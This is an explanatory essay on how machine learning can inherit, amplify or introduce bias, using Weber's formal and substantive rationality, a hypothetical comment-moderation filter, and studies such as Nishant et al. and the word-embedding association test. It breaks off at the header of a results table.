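# Does machine learning turn human communication into biased outputs? Formal rationality, data and algorithms

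## Formal rationality, substantive rationality and the meanings of bias

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The examples are often things that people have said to one another. A newspaper might, for instance, use 100,000 old reader comments, each of which a moderator either kept or removed, to build a model for handling new ones. A reader then writes, "They told my mother to go back where she came from." The sentence contains an insult, but most people would see at once that the reader is reporting it. The model estimates the probability that a moderator would have removed the comment at, say, 0.91. The newspaper's website hides every comment that scores above 0.8, including this one.

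The model may have failed for one or more of three reasons. Perhaps the moderators tended to remove immigrants' complaints about how other people treat them, and the model reproduced that tendency. This is an example of the inheritance claim, that a model reproduces the judgements in its training data. Perhaps the moderators' tendency was slight and training strengthened it, which is the amplification claim. Or perhaps the moderators handled such comments well, and the model failed because it calculates from words and cannot interpret what a person means by them. This is the misreading claim, which scholars who build on the sociologist Max Weber defend against researchers who blame only the data. The difference matters because hiring fairer moderators would correct an inherited bias but not a misreading.

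### Weber's two kinds of rationality

Weber (1864–1920) wanted to understand why modern businesses, courts and government offices run largely on calculation and general rules. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), the English translation of the first part of the posthumous *Economy and Society*, he distinguished two senses in which economic life can be rational. Formal rationality is the extent of "quantitative calculation or accounting" that is technically possible and that people actually carry out. A household that accounts for all its spending is formally rational whether it buys food or alcohol. Substantive rationality is the degree to which economic life provides a group of people adequately with goods, judged by "a given set of ultimate values no matter what they may be".

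Money matters a great deal to formal rationality because it allows more calculation than anything else. Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who wrote the introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, explained that money gives different kinds of goods a common measure. A firm can then guide its decisions by one figure, its profit or loss.

Substantive rationality is much messier. Weber called the concept "full of difficulties" because there is no end to the values by which someone might judge an economy, such as social equality, a hierarchy of classes or the power of a state to wage war. These values need not be just. A comment policy designed to silence a minority would be substantively rational by the standards of the people who wanted the minority silenced. Anyone who faults a model on substantive grounds therefore has to name the values in question. Nor did Weber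 mean "formally rational" as praise or blame. In a neighbouring passage on technique, he gives the example of an engineer who uses the most modern methods to produce ordinary air. Nobody could fault the engineering, although nobody needs the product.

Formal and substantive rationality can conflict. One reason, which Parsons drew from the text, is that producers in a market respond to "effective demand", meaning wants backed by money. Bread goes to those who can pay for it, so people may go hungry even when every ledger in the country balances and contains no errors.

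The social theorist Jon Elster traced the idea beyond economics, through law and administration, in the opening chapter of Turner (2000), *The Cambridge Companion to Weber*. A formally rational court attends only to "unambiguous general characteristics of the facts of the case". A formally rational office has general rules, a hierarchy and trained full-time officials. In each setting, people decide individual cases by general rules, and outsiders can predict the result. Broadly, then, formal rationality is conduct governed by calculation and general rules. Its test is how calculable the conduct is, whatever the worth of its results.

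Elster also warned against confusing formal and substantive rationality with another of Weber's pairs, instrumental and value rationality. People often confuse them because both pairs seem to set calculation against values. *The Irrationality Factor (Part 1)*, a teaching page by Elwell, equates formal with instrumental rationality and substantive with value rationality. But instrumental and value rationality describe how an individual acts. An instrumentally rational person picks the means that will best achieve some end. A value-rational person does something because it is right in itself, whatever the consequences, like a captain who goes down with the ship. Formal and substantive rationality mostly describe institutions. Unlike a value-rational person, a substantively rational institution aims at particular consequences, such as a certain distribution of income, and adjusts its conduct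 to achieve them.

Formal rationality is different from choosing means to ends. Elster compared it to drawing lots. An organisation may adopt a lottery because lotteries are efficient, but efficiency does not determine who wins. Similarly, the newspaper may automate its moderation to save money, which is instrumentally rational, but the saving does not explain why this comment scored 0.91.

Weber's remark about law bears most directly on bias. In a passage on bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* (1968 English translation, p. 980), which Elster quotes, Weber writes that the propertyless masses "are not served by the formal 'equality before the law'" or by the calculable courts and offices that bourgeois interests demand. A court that applies one rule to a landlord and a penniless tenant does not narrow the gap between them. Weber reasoned that the propertyless want justice and administration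 to make up for their worse chances in life. To do that, officials would have to consider the particular person and circumstances, which formal procedure requires them to disregard.

Informal justice is not necessarily kinder. In the same discussion, Weber described English courts as less formally rational than those of the Continent, and added that their organisation and procedure largely denied justice to the economically weak. Neither applying a rule equally nor dropping it guarantees equal results. Elster also pointed out that even if formal rationality serves the economically powerful, it would be absurd to infer that they set it up for that purpose.

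### How training works

Much of the data used to train machine learning models is human communication. Some of it is running text, such as books, articles and web pages, written for human readers. Some of it is comments that people address to one another in the middle of a particular quarrel or joke, which an outsider can easily misunderstand. The data also includes labels, where a person answers a fixed question about an item ("abusive or not?"), and ratings, where a person scores an answer or picks the better of two. A label is also a message, though it may look more like a measurement, because one person asked a question and another interpreted and answered it. The answer carries traces of the person who gave it. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, give the example of an annotator whose mood or culture influences the sentiment labels they choose for images.

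Thermometer readings and chess results are not communication in this sense. Text that another model wrote is second-hand communication. Waters and Honenberger describe a language model that learns geography partly from the output of earlier models, and so magnifies their errors and their English-speaking slant.

The model itself is a long formula containing adjustable numbers, its parameters. Software turns each comment into numbers, the formula combines these with the parameters, and out comes a probability. To improve the parameters, engineers need an objective: a numerical quantity that training makes as small or as large as possible. A common choice works like this. For each old comment, take the probability *p* that the model gave to what the moderator actually did, and charge a penalty of −ln *p*. If the moderator removed the comment and the model had put the chance of removal at 0.8,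 the penalty is 0.22. If the model had put it at 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. Over *N* comments the objective is the average penalty,

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ),

where xᵢ is a comment, yᵢ is the moderator's decision on it and θ stands for all the parameters together.

Optimisation is the search for parameters that make L, the average penalty, small. For every parameter, the software calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, then moves the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L. It repeats this many times. Every step uses the moderators' decisions, but their reasons affect the calculation only if those reasons left some trace in the words.

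Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, in two stages that use the same machinery. The first and larger stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Its penalty depends on the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers. At this stage, a model can continue a racist tirade as fluently as a sermon.

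Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers train it further on sample instructions paired with good replies. They also ask people which of two replies is better, train a separate reward model on those comparisons to score replies, and adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. For some tasks, such as arithmetic, a program can check the answer and issue the reward without human raters.

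This procedure is formally rational in a fairly strict sense. The same formula handles every comment "without regard for persons", as Weber said of officials, and a single figure measures success. Like money in an economy, the penalty makes unlike things comparable. Hiding a plea for help and hiding a bad joke incur the same penalty if the model assigned them the same probabilities. Suppose that one comment in a thousand reports an insult, as the reader's did. A model could get every one of those wrong, lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, and still rate as very good by the measure that guides its training.

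Machine learning fits Weber's account of law less closely. A lawyer can state a formal rule of law in advance and tell a client what to expect from it. A large trained model applies a rule made up of millions or billions of parameters, which no one wrote and no one can read like a statute. Weber noted that jurists angrily rejected the picture of the judge as an automaton that takes in files and costs and produces a verdict with reasons. A comment filter comes rather close to that picture, except that it gives no reasons. Post-training complicates the comparison further, because developers choose its examples and rating instructions with values in mind, and so pursue substantive ends by formal means. Weber's terms leave open how well that can work.

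### Three meanings of bias

Much of the disagreement about biased machines arises because "bias" has several meanings, only some of which imply wrongdoing.

Statistical bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value, written E[estimate] − true value, where E is the average over many repetitions. Waters and Honenberger imagine four field workers who collect ecological data, one of whom produces inflated values. If the four measure equal numbers of plants and the careless one reads 8 centimetres too high, the overall average will be 2 centimetres too high. Another season of measurements by the same four people would not remove the error, so the estimate is biased even though nobody has suffered an injustice.

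Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lets a learning method prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Without it, a method could not learn anything. Suppose three yes-or-no features describe every comment, so that eight kinds of comment are possible, and the moderators have dealt with six of them. There are four ways to assign "keep" and "remove" to the remaining two kinds, and all four are consistent with the moderators' past decisions. Only an assumption from outside those decisions can favour one of the four. Waters and Honenberger give the example of a researcher who must choose *k* when using k-means, a method that sorts items into *k* clusters. They think such a bias may be acceptable and advise researchers to try different assumptions and compare the results.

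The accusation is that machine learning outputs are unfairly biased, meaning that they systematically disadvantage a person or group on unreasonable grounds. This wording goes back to *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, which Stinson (2022) quotes in *Fuck the Algorithm*. Under their definition, a system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate".

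Stinson's example is alphabetical order, a seemingly neutral rule. In 2020 Toronto-area school boards used it to assign pupils to online classrooms, then fell behind in hiring teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late. Most of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. In United States census data for 2000, Stinson found that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. The boards applied the same rule to every child, but the children of one ethnic group lost schooling because of it, which illustrates Weber's point about formal law. The same rule can also be harmless. Stinson once supervised a university examination in which alphabetical order had filled one hall almost entirely with Asian students, but they were not disadvantaged because the hall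 had the same desks and lighting as the others.

These meanings of bias also differ because accurate data can lead to an unfair decision. Waters and Honenberger describe a loan-approval algorithm trained on American repayment records from 1931 to 2023, a period that includes open financial discrimination against women and non-white borrowers. The records may be accurate as history but may still be an unfair guide to who deserves a loan in the future.

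The meanings of bias are worth keeping separate because one kind can lead to another. Suppose the newspaper's model treats a comment as a bag of words, ignoring their order. This is an inductive bias, common in simple text filters. It could well make the model overestimate, on average, the chance that moderators would remove comments that quote an insult, which would be a statistical bias. The people who quote such insults are disproportionately the people who receive them. If the site then hides their comments, the bias is unfair, even though no one meant to treat any comment unfairly.

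### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum also classified morally objectionable bias by its source, and their classification is still the usual starting point. Preexisting bias exists in society, or in the individuals who design a system, independently of the system and usually before it. The moderators' prejudices would be an example. Technical bias comes from the design itself, for example from a screen too small to show every option, a misused random-number generator, an algorithm used in a setting that does not suit it, or an imperfect attempt to formalize an ambiguous concept. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, typically some time after the design is finished, because knowledge has changed or because the users differ from those the designers expected. One example is written instructions for people who cannot read. In the newspaper's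 case, an example would be a word that was an insult when the moderators worked but that its targets have since adopted as a name for themselves.

The inheritance claim is about preexisting bias. The misreading claim fits best, though imperfectly, under technical bias, because "abusive" is an ambiguous concept that loses some of its meaning when a designer reduces it to a yes or a no. Stinson calls technical bias "more of a hodge-podge of examples" and doubts that the whole division is fine-grained enough for present purposes. The test case is Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps in the road during car journeys and reported them to a city's repair system. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they reported more bumps. It is hard to say whether to blame the unequal distribution of phones (preexisting), the reliance on a sensor that only certain phones have (technical)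 or the mismatch between the expected users and the real ones (emergent).

Stinson recommends separating the question of where in the system the bias sits from the question of who, if anyone, is to blame for it. Bias can enter when people choose the problem, collect the data, design the algorithm, build the model or put it to use, and locating it at one of these stages isn't enough to show that anyone is to blame. The moderators might have worked conscientiously for years on comments that still gave the model no way to distinguish insults from comments that report them.

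## The argument that calculation itself produces bias

The misreading claim is the central claim of *The formal rationality of artificial intelligence-based algorithms and the problem of bias* (Nishant, Schneckenberg and Ravishankar, 2024), a study published online in 2023 and in the *Journal of Information Technology* the following year. The three researchers, from universities in Canada, France and Britain, observe that most research on biased AI has blamed either the data or the "bounded rationality" of software engineers, meaning the limits of knowledge, time and brainpower that constrain everyone's decisions. They think this research has neglected the way algorithms themselves calculate.

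1. Machine learning algorithms are formally rational. They sort and judge data mechanically, by mathematical optimisation.
2. Real-world data, such as user comments, contain values, norms and moral judgements, whose meaning depends on context.
3. Interpreting these requires substantive rationality, which the authors describe as a "values-based understanding and apprehension of context".
4. Formal rationality cannot supply that understanding. When something in the data does not fit, an algorithm ignores the discrepancy or "rectifies" it, and so loses information and meaning.
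5. Decisions that rest on what remains are liable to be poor and biased.

The conclusion is that an algorithm can introduce its own bias "even when data is generated in a largely bias-free context". In its summary of the study, Rennes School of Business makes the stronger claim that this can happen "even when the training data is unbiased". On this view, the newspaper's model might have hidden the reader's report of an insult even if the moderators had always been fair.

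### Calculation and understanding

Premise 1 is the least controversial. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, liken machine learning to a bureaucracy because it classifies people and things, and to a market because it allocates and adjusts as it goes. Weber thought both institutions were highly calculable. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) describes machine learning as perhaps the best current example of Weber's idea that people can, in principle, "master all things by calculation", but adds that computation is not limited to AI.

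That addition somewhat complicates the argument of Nishant and colleagues, who present the distinction between formal and substantive rationality as a difference between AI and people. Weber's own examples of formal rationality were accountants, judges and officials. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, points out that one person alone rarely decides who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Organisations surround such decisions with formal rules, partly because individual judgement is subjective and inconsistent. A fair comparison would therefore often be between the model and an organisation that follows formal rules, rather than a wise and attentive individual.

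The same chapter gives a good example of misreading. An assessor was filling in a form for an automated system that decided whether ill people qualified for a state-funded caregiver. In the field for foot problems, the assessor entered that the person had none, because the person was an amputee. The entry was literally accurate, and the people involved need not have been prejudiced, but any software that counted foot problems as a reason for help would have rated the person's need as lower. The chapter uses the case to illustrate software that applies rules written by people, a kind of software in which such misreadings occurred before machine learning.

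Premise 3 also changes Weber's meaning. Weber treats substantive rationality as a standard for judging conduct, whereas Nishant and colleagues treat it as something more like an ability to grasp what people value and mean. A person can have that ability without meeting the standard. A moderator might understand that the reader is reporting an insult and still show bias by removing the comment because the newspaper's owner dislikes immigrants. So even if premise 3 is true, the ability it describes does not protect against prejudice.

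The argument depends mainly on premise 4, which faces an obvious objection. The newspaper's model learns from moderators who did understand the comments. If they consistently kept comments that reported insults, training would penalise the model for getting such comments wrong. Under the penalty −ln *p*, the model would receive a penalty of 2.41 for giving one of these comments a 0.91 chance of removal, but only 0.11 for giving it a 0.1 chance. Training would therefore push the model towards the decisions of people who have the concept of reporting an insult, even though the objective does not contain it.

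Whether the model learns to interpret such comments correctly depends on how many it sees, whether their wording distinguishes them from other comments, and what the model can represent. A model that ignores word order could not distinguish two comments made of the same words in a different order, however long it trained. That would be a failure to interpret, but it would come from one inductive bias, which a different model might not share.

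*(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey of the field, gives another reason to doubt that formal rationality itself causes bias. It distinguishes statistical learning, which takes in human biases through its data, from systems built on explicit logic, whose failures come more from their design. The logic-based systems follow formal rules at least as strictly, but they do not generally show the same biases, although people can build biases into them and they fail in other ways. If calculation by rules were enough to produce a certain bias, one would expect to find it in both kinds of system.

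### The evidence from user comments

Nishant and colleagues supplemented their conceptual argument with an analysis of 22 datasets of user comments, including some for chatbots in financial services. They first analysed the text to bring out nuances that depend on context. Then they combined unsupervised learning, which finds groupings in unlabelled data, with supervised learning, which learns from labelled examples. They concluded that the algorithms characterised and judged categories of data mechanically. Finally, they examined an AI tool for moral judgement and found that it performed inadequately in complex contexts.

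These steps support different premises. The text analysis is evidence for premise 2, which few people would dispute anyway. The machine learning experiments are relevant to premises 1 and 4, because they concern what happens to the nuances when an algorithm processes them. The moral judgement tool comes closest to testing the conclusion, but it is a single tool, and its failures might be specific to its design or training.

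Moral judgement is also hard to test, because somebody has to decide what the right answers are. If a tool calls it wrong to report a colleague for a minor theft and the researchers disagree, the tool may have misread the situation by missing a detail, or it may have read the situation correctly but learned from people who put loyalty first. Weber's point that an economy can be judged by an endless number of values applies here too.

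The paper's practical advice is a two-by-two matrix showing where formal rationality is adequate and where human judgement is needed. According to the school's summary, its two dimensions are how far values and context shaped the training data and whether the decisions require an understanding of them. When values and context matter to neither, as with standard financial reports and management dashboards, automation is ideal. When the data are full of human values but the decisions don't require understanding them, the paper recommends adding random human checks. When the decisions do require it, people should supervise, as in medical diagnosis or an unprecedented crisis that makes models based on past data irrelevant.

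The matrix is sensible, but it requires an organisation to know in advance which decisions need human understanding, and a decision can look routine until an unusual case appears. Suppose the newspaper regards comment moderation as routine and has someone check a random 1% of the model's decisions. Out of 100,000 comments, 100 report an insult, and the model wrongly hides all of them. The checker will read 1,000 comments and can expect to see one of the 100. Random checks are a poor way to find such rare misreadings, although they are a good way to estimate the overall error rate.

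### What would support or refute each claim

The misreading claim competes with the inheritance and amplification claims, though all three could be true of the same model. Each predicts biased outputs, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ in how bias in the outputs should change when bias in the data changes.

Take the gap between two groups in the share of harmless comments that get removed. If moderators wrongly removed 6% of immigrants' harmless comments and 4% of everyone else's, the gap in the data is 2 percentage points. As a simplification, write

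gap in outputs = *a* + *k* × gap in data.

If a model only inherits bias, *a* is 0 and *k* is about 1, so the model's gap will also be about 2 points. If it amplifies bias, *k* is greater than 1. Misreading adds an amount *a* that would be there even if the moderators had treated both groups alike.

Now suppose the model's gap is 8 points. Inheritance alone cannot explain this, but amplification can, with *k* = 4, and so can inheritance together with misreading, with *k* = 1 and *a* = 6. The newspaper could not tell from this one dataset which explanation is right. It would need to retrain the model on comments that a careful panel had relabelled so that the gap in the data was zero. If the model's gap then fell to zero, that would support amplification and count against misreading. If it fell only to 6 points, something other than biased labels would be producing the remaining gap.

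The word "largely" in the study's conclusion therefore matters, because data from a largely bias-free context may still contain a little bias, and a defender of the amplification claim could argue that training amplified it. To rule that out, a researcher has to measure how much bias the data contain, and preferably vary the amount.

Even if a gap survives fair relabelling, it could come from what the newspaper fed into the calculation rather than from the calculation itself. The model may have had too few comments by immigrants to learn from, or it may have received each comment on its own while the moderators could see the whole discussion. The second explanation could be tested by showing people the same isolated comments. If they make the same mistakes, the missing context explains the errors at least as well as any defect in formal rationality.

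A more direct test of misreading would use pairs of comments containing the same insult, once aimed at someone and once reported by its target. The claim gains support if people reliably tell the two apart and models do not, even when the models are given plenty of fair examples and the same context as the people. If some model trained by ordinary optimisation does as well as people on new pairs, premise 4 is false as a general statement about calculation, though it may still be true of weaker models.

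### From poor decisions to unfair ones

Even if the model does misread, that doesn't show it is biased in the sense that worries most people. The meaning of "bias" changes between premise 4 and the conclusion. The school's summary opens with two examples of unfair bias, facial recognition systems that misidentify people of colour more often and hiring algorithms that disadvantage women and minorities. But the argument itself concerns lost meaning and "poor decisions", which are errors.

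Suppose immigrants write 10,000 harmless comments on the newspaper's site and other readers write 90,000. Of these, 2% of the immigrants' comments (200) and 0.2% of the others' (180) report an insult. The model hides all 380 and makes no other mistakes with harmless comments, so it is right about 99.62% of them. It has no information about who wrote them, yet a harmless comment is ten times as likely to be hidden if an immigrant wrote it. This bias is unfair because the immigrants did nothing to deserve it, and it comes only from misclassifying comments that report insults.

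But another model could also make 380 mistakes, with 38 on immigrants' comments and 342 on everyone else's. Both groups would then lose 0.38% of their harmless comments. The decisions would be just as poor, but neither group would be worse off than the other. If the mistakes were also haphazard, with the model overestimating the chance of removal about as often as it underestimated it, there might not even be a statistical bias.

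A poor decision is therefore not necessarily a biased one. The argument also needs the premise that misreadings harm some people more than others, and do so on unreasonable grounds. That seems plausible for comment moderation, since the people who most often report insults are those who receive them. It is less obvious for a bank's chatbot that takes a sarcastic "great, another fee" for praise. Anyone who calls the chatbot unfairly biased has to show that its mistakes harm some group of customers more than others.

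### Earlier versions of the argument

The extra premise is close to an idea that the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg had worked out long before. People usually think of fairness as applying the same standard to everyone, and of bias as a departure from it, as when a manager hires a nephew over a better candidate. In *Transforming Technology*, Feenberg (2002) calls this "substantive" bias. A subtler kind occurs when the same standard is applied to people who are not comparable, or "under conditions that favor some at the expense of others". Borrowing from Weber, Feenberg calls this "formal" bias. For example, rich and poor are equal before the law, but only the rich can afford good lawyers. Similarly, a computer that grades a culturally biased test takes no account of social distinctions, but the test still favours one group. The alphabetical class lists that made Chinese-Canadian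 pupils in Toronto miss two weeks of school also fit this description.

Feenberg takes the underlying method from Karl Marx's analysis of wages, which he retells in *Marxism and the Critique of Social Rationality* without trying to revive Marxist economics. Suppose that the food and other necessities a worker needs for a day take five hours of labour to produce. On the theory Marx inherited, a day's labour power is then worth five hours. The factory owner pays that price in full, but sets the working day at ten hours and keeps the extra five hours' worth of goods. The exchange is fair, but it produces inequality because one party owns the factory and can decide how long the day will be. Feenberg therefore disagrees with Marx's contemporary Proudhon, who declared that property is theft, since he thinks no complex economy could survive on plain robbery.

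*The Mediation is the Message* (Feenberg, 2013) describes two ways formal bias can arise. One is through the setting in which a tool is used. An early navigator's map might represent a coastline very well yet serve only the people coming to conquer it, because the inhabitants could get around without one. The other is through design, as with tools made for the right hand. The newspaper's filter could be biased in both ways. Its designers chose a model that ignores who is speaking in a comment, and they used it on a site where some readers receive far more insults than others.

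Feenberg's account therefore explains how a system can be unfair without making errors, but it weakens the claim that calculation itself is to blame. Formal bias requires no misreading, and the grading computer may mark every answer correctly. Feenberg explicitly places the bias in how neutral elements, such as the gears and levers of an assembly line, fit together in a particular society. He thinks "romantic" critics of modern life are mistaken to find prejudice in rationality itself. On this view, the same optimisation would be harmless on a site where everyone reported insults equally often.

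More than one design will usually work. Feenberg cites the historian David Noble's research on machine tools, which engineers could automate in two ways. General Electric's system recorded a skilled worker's movements and played them back. It found no buyers because managers were waiting for a digital system that was expected to make the craftsmen unnecessary. Noble attributed the choice to managers' hostility to craft labour, not to neutral technical or economic reasons. The newspaper faces a similar choice between the two comment filters. Both make 380 mistakes, so if it picks the one that silences immigrants, or never thinks to compare them, the formula did not determine that decision.

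Research on standardised decisions supports the same conclusion. Employers and officials often adopt fixed rules hoping to remove individual prejudice. *Standardizing Biases* (2021) argues that such rules can have very different effects on racial inequality, depending on their details. If so, formal procedures do not consistently make bias worse or better.

Feenberg sets a demanding standard of proof, however. To establish formal bias in a test or a technology, a critic must show that the discriminatory result is no accident and "reproduces a relationship of domination". Misread comments alone would not be enough. The critic would also have to connect the hidden comments to the position immigrants already occupy, for instance by showing that the filter makes it harder for them to complain about how others treat them.

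The management scholars Lindebaum, Vesa and Den Hond (2020) had already discussed algorithms as carriers of formal rationality in *Insights from "the machine stops" to better understand rational assumptions*, which starts from E. M. Forster's short story about people who depend on a machine for everything. Moser and colleagues (2021), who include two of the same authors, cite the essay for the worry that calculation might eventually replace judgement if people come to believe that the two are the same. Because this worry is about people's habits, it applies even when the algorithm is accurate. A newspaper whose filter made no mistakes could still end up with no staff who knew how to think about a difficult comment.

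*The Optimization Trap*, a more recent article by Jemielniak, argues that AI often makes an organisation's decisions less rational even as its predictions become more accurate. It makes much of the case against calculation without relying on the word "bias", and it draws on Herbert Simon, the economist who developed the idea of bounded rationality, rather than on Weber. For Jemielniak, a rational organisation notices when its categories do not fit and asks whether its goal is worth pursuing. One example is automated welfare systems in the United States, which denied benefits to people who clearly qualified. A homeless applicant might lack the fixed address that the intake software required, and the software could not recognise that its categories were inadequate. These denials were unfair as well as bad decisions, but the argument doesn't have to treat every bad decision as unfair.

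### From comment classifiers to language models

Nishant and colleagues drew their evidence from user comments and a tool for moral judgement but extend their conclusion to chatbots. According to the school's summary, systems such as ChatGPT learn from data with "high substantive rationality" and struggle with complex questions that require it. Nishant and colleagues expect human intervention to become more necessary as AI advances.

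Results from classifiers probably don't carry over so easily to language models. A comment filter has to reduce every comment to "keep" or "remove", which may cause some of the loss of meaning that premise 4 describes. A language model can reply that the reader is quoting somebody else, and it can take into account the whole discussion, the newspaper's rules and the reasons for them. Its developers have usually also adjusted it, in post-training, to match people's judgements of good and bad answers. The model may still misunderstand the comment, but a simple classifier's failure is weak evidence that it will.

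On the other hand, a language model is still the product of numerical optimisation, so premise 1 applies to it as much as to any filter. What follows depends on how one reads premise 4. It may mean that calculation can never, in principle, amount to an understanding of values, however good the results look. Stein and Shollo (2025) raise a related doubt in *Microfoundations of rationality in the age of AI*, where they identify an assumption behind the promises made for AI that thinking is only information processing. On this reading, experiments on 22 datasets can do little to establish premise 4, and it no longer predicts bad decisions, since a system without understanding might still decide every case correctly. Alternatively, premise 4 may be an empirical claim that such systems do get values and context wrong. The experiments then count as evidence, but only about systems like the ones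 tested, and the claim must be tested again on each new generation of models. The conclusion about bias and poor decisions requires this empirical reading.

*Making Choices Rational* argues that the idea that a decision is a calculation over alternatives entered AI research through choices people could have made differently, and that AI could therefore look different. The limits of one generation of systems may come from how it was designed, which gives some reason to expect change.

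There is some indirect evidence on newer models. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) gave a range of language models established questionnaires about rational belief and choice. The models scored well overall, especially the larger ones, and did better on concrete scenarios than on abstract ones. If calculation always became less reliable as context grew richer, one would expect the reverse. But these questionnaires don't test whether a model can interpret what an insulted reader means, let alone whether it treats such readers fairly.

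Language models may also make errors that the study's proposed remedy handles badly. *Administrative Decision-Making with Generative AI* emphasises that they tend to produce plausible but inaccurate statements, which officials may be unable to verify. When a filter hides a harmless comment, a human checker can see the mistake by reading it. A language model might hide the same comment and add a fluent explanation that the reader was "directing abuse at immigrants", and a checker with a few hundred more comments to review could well accept it.

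## How a language model learns social judgements from word statistics

A moderator who removes a comment has at least judged it. Most pretraining text comes from people who were doing something else, such as describing a football match or complaining about a landlord, and the model's only task is to predict what they wrote next. This task still teaches the model to link nurses with women or old age with slow learning, because of the penalty that training minimises.

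### Why prediction reproduces the text

Suppose the training text contains 100 sentences that begin "The nurse said that" and continue with "she" or "he". In 80 of them the next word is "she". The model gives "she" a probability *q* and "he" the remaining 1 − *q*. Using the same logarithmic penalty as the newspaper's filter, its average penalty over the 100 sentences is

−0.8 ln *q* − 0.2 ln(1 − *q*).

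The average penalty is 0.69 if *q* is 0.5 and 0.64 if *q* is 0.95. The minimum is 0.50, at *q* = 0.8, the only point where the slope of the expression, −0.8/*q* + 0.2/(1 − *q*), is zero. Training moves the model away from even odds because they raise the average penalty by 0.19 above this minimum, though an editor who knows that men can be nurses might prefer them.

The same holds for any context and any number of possible next words. Let p(w) be the share of cases in which word w follows a certain context in the text, and q(w) the probability that the model gives it. The average penalty is called the cross-entropy. Since ln q(w) equals ln p(w) − ln[p(w)/q(w)], it splits into two parts:

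−Σ p(w) ln q(w) = −Σ p(w) ln p(w) + Σ p(w) ln[p(w)/q(w)].

The first part is the entropy of the text, a measure of how unpredictable the next word is. It does not contain q, so training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q(w) = p(w) for every word. This is because the logarithm of a number x is never more than x − 1, and equals it only when x = 1, so the divergence's negative, Σ p(w) ln[q(w)/p(w)], is never more than Σ q(w) − Σ p(w), which is at most zero. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model matches the text's conditional frequencies. In the nurse example, the entropy is 0.50, and the extra 0.19 for even odds is the divergence.

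Perfect prediction is the purest case of the inheritance claim, with *a* = 0 and *k* = 1 in the earlier equation for the gap between two groups. The derivation holds whether or not the frequencies are fair, or even accurate. If every nurse were a man and writers still wrote "she" 80% of the time, the best prediction for "she" would still be 0.8. But the calculation adds no bias of its own, so any further bias has to come from the ways real training falls short of the ideal, or from what people do with the probabilities afterwards.

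Real training does not match word frequencies perfectly. Most long passages occur only once, so the model has no frequency to match and has to generalise from similar passages using its inductive bias. Bias can also grow simply because a program always picks the likeliest word. If "she" is the likeliest word in a sentence, the program will write "she" 100 times out of 100, even if the training text sometimes uses another word there.

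A language model's predictions are also conditional on the context. If a sentence begins "The nurse scratched his beard and said that", the next pronoun in ordinary text will nearly always be "he", and a good model will predict it. The association between nurses and women has its main effect when the context leaves the nurse's gender open, as it does in many of the situations where people worry about stereotypes.

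More text of the same kind does not solve the problem, because it only gives the model a better estimate of the same frequencies. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports such an experiment on models that learn from images paired with text. Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion examples did not reduce the association between gender and occupation. Models trained on raw web data were also much more likely to label a randomly chosen image "Male" than "Female", and the larger dataset did not change that.

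### Counting associations

Researchers can also look for associations in the text directly, without training a model. Raw counts are misleading, because "she" appears near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂[P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))].

Suppose that in a million short stretches of text, or windows, "nurse" appears in 1,000, "she" in 100,000 and both words in 300. If the words were unrelated, "she" would appear in a tenth of the windows that contain "nurse", which is 100. The actual count is three times that, so the pointwise mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Suppose also that "he" appears in 200,000 windows, 100 of which contain "nurse". The expected count is 200, so the pointwise mutual information for "he" and "nurse" is log₂ 0.5, or −1. The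 difference, 2.58, is a simple measure of how strongly this text links nurses with women rather than men.

Such counts do not capture what the writer meant. The sentence "Nobody should assume that a nurse is a she" puts "nurse" and "she" in the same window, which strengthens the association the writer is objecting to. Calculation does misrepresent a value judgement here, but the problem is limited. A language model predicts from the whole passage, including "nobody should assume", so it can in principle learn that such sentences continue differently from ones that make the assumption.

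### The word-embedding association test

Before today's language models, many programs represented words by embeddings, which give each word a vector, or list of numbers, so that words used in similar surroundings have similar vectors. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) examined a widely used set of embeddings called GloVe. It gives each word 300 numbers, computed from counts of which words occurred near one another in 840 billion words of web text.

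The study adapted a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. People are faster, for example, when they have to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For a word w and two sets of attribute words A and B, say pleasant and unpleasant ones, they calculated

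s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

If "rose" had an average similarity of 0.3 with the pleasant words and 0.1 with the unpleasant ones, its score would be 0.2. The effect size for two sets of target words X and Y, such as flowers and insects, is then

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

The effect size has a maximum of 2, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. To check that a result was not due to chance, the researchers calculated how often randomly dividing the target words into two equal sets would produce as large a difference.

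They took their word lists from earlier studies of people and replicated every association they tested. The table gives some of the results.

| Targets and attributes | Effect size in people | Effect size in embeddings |
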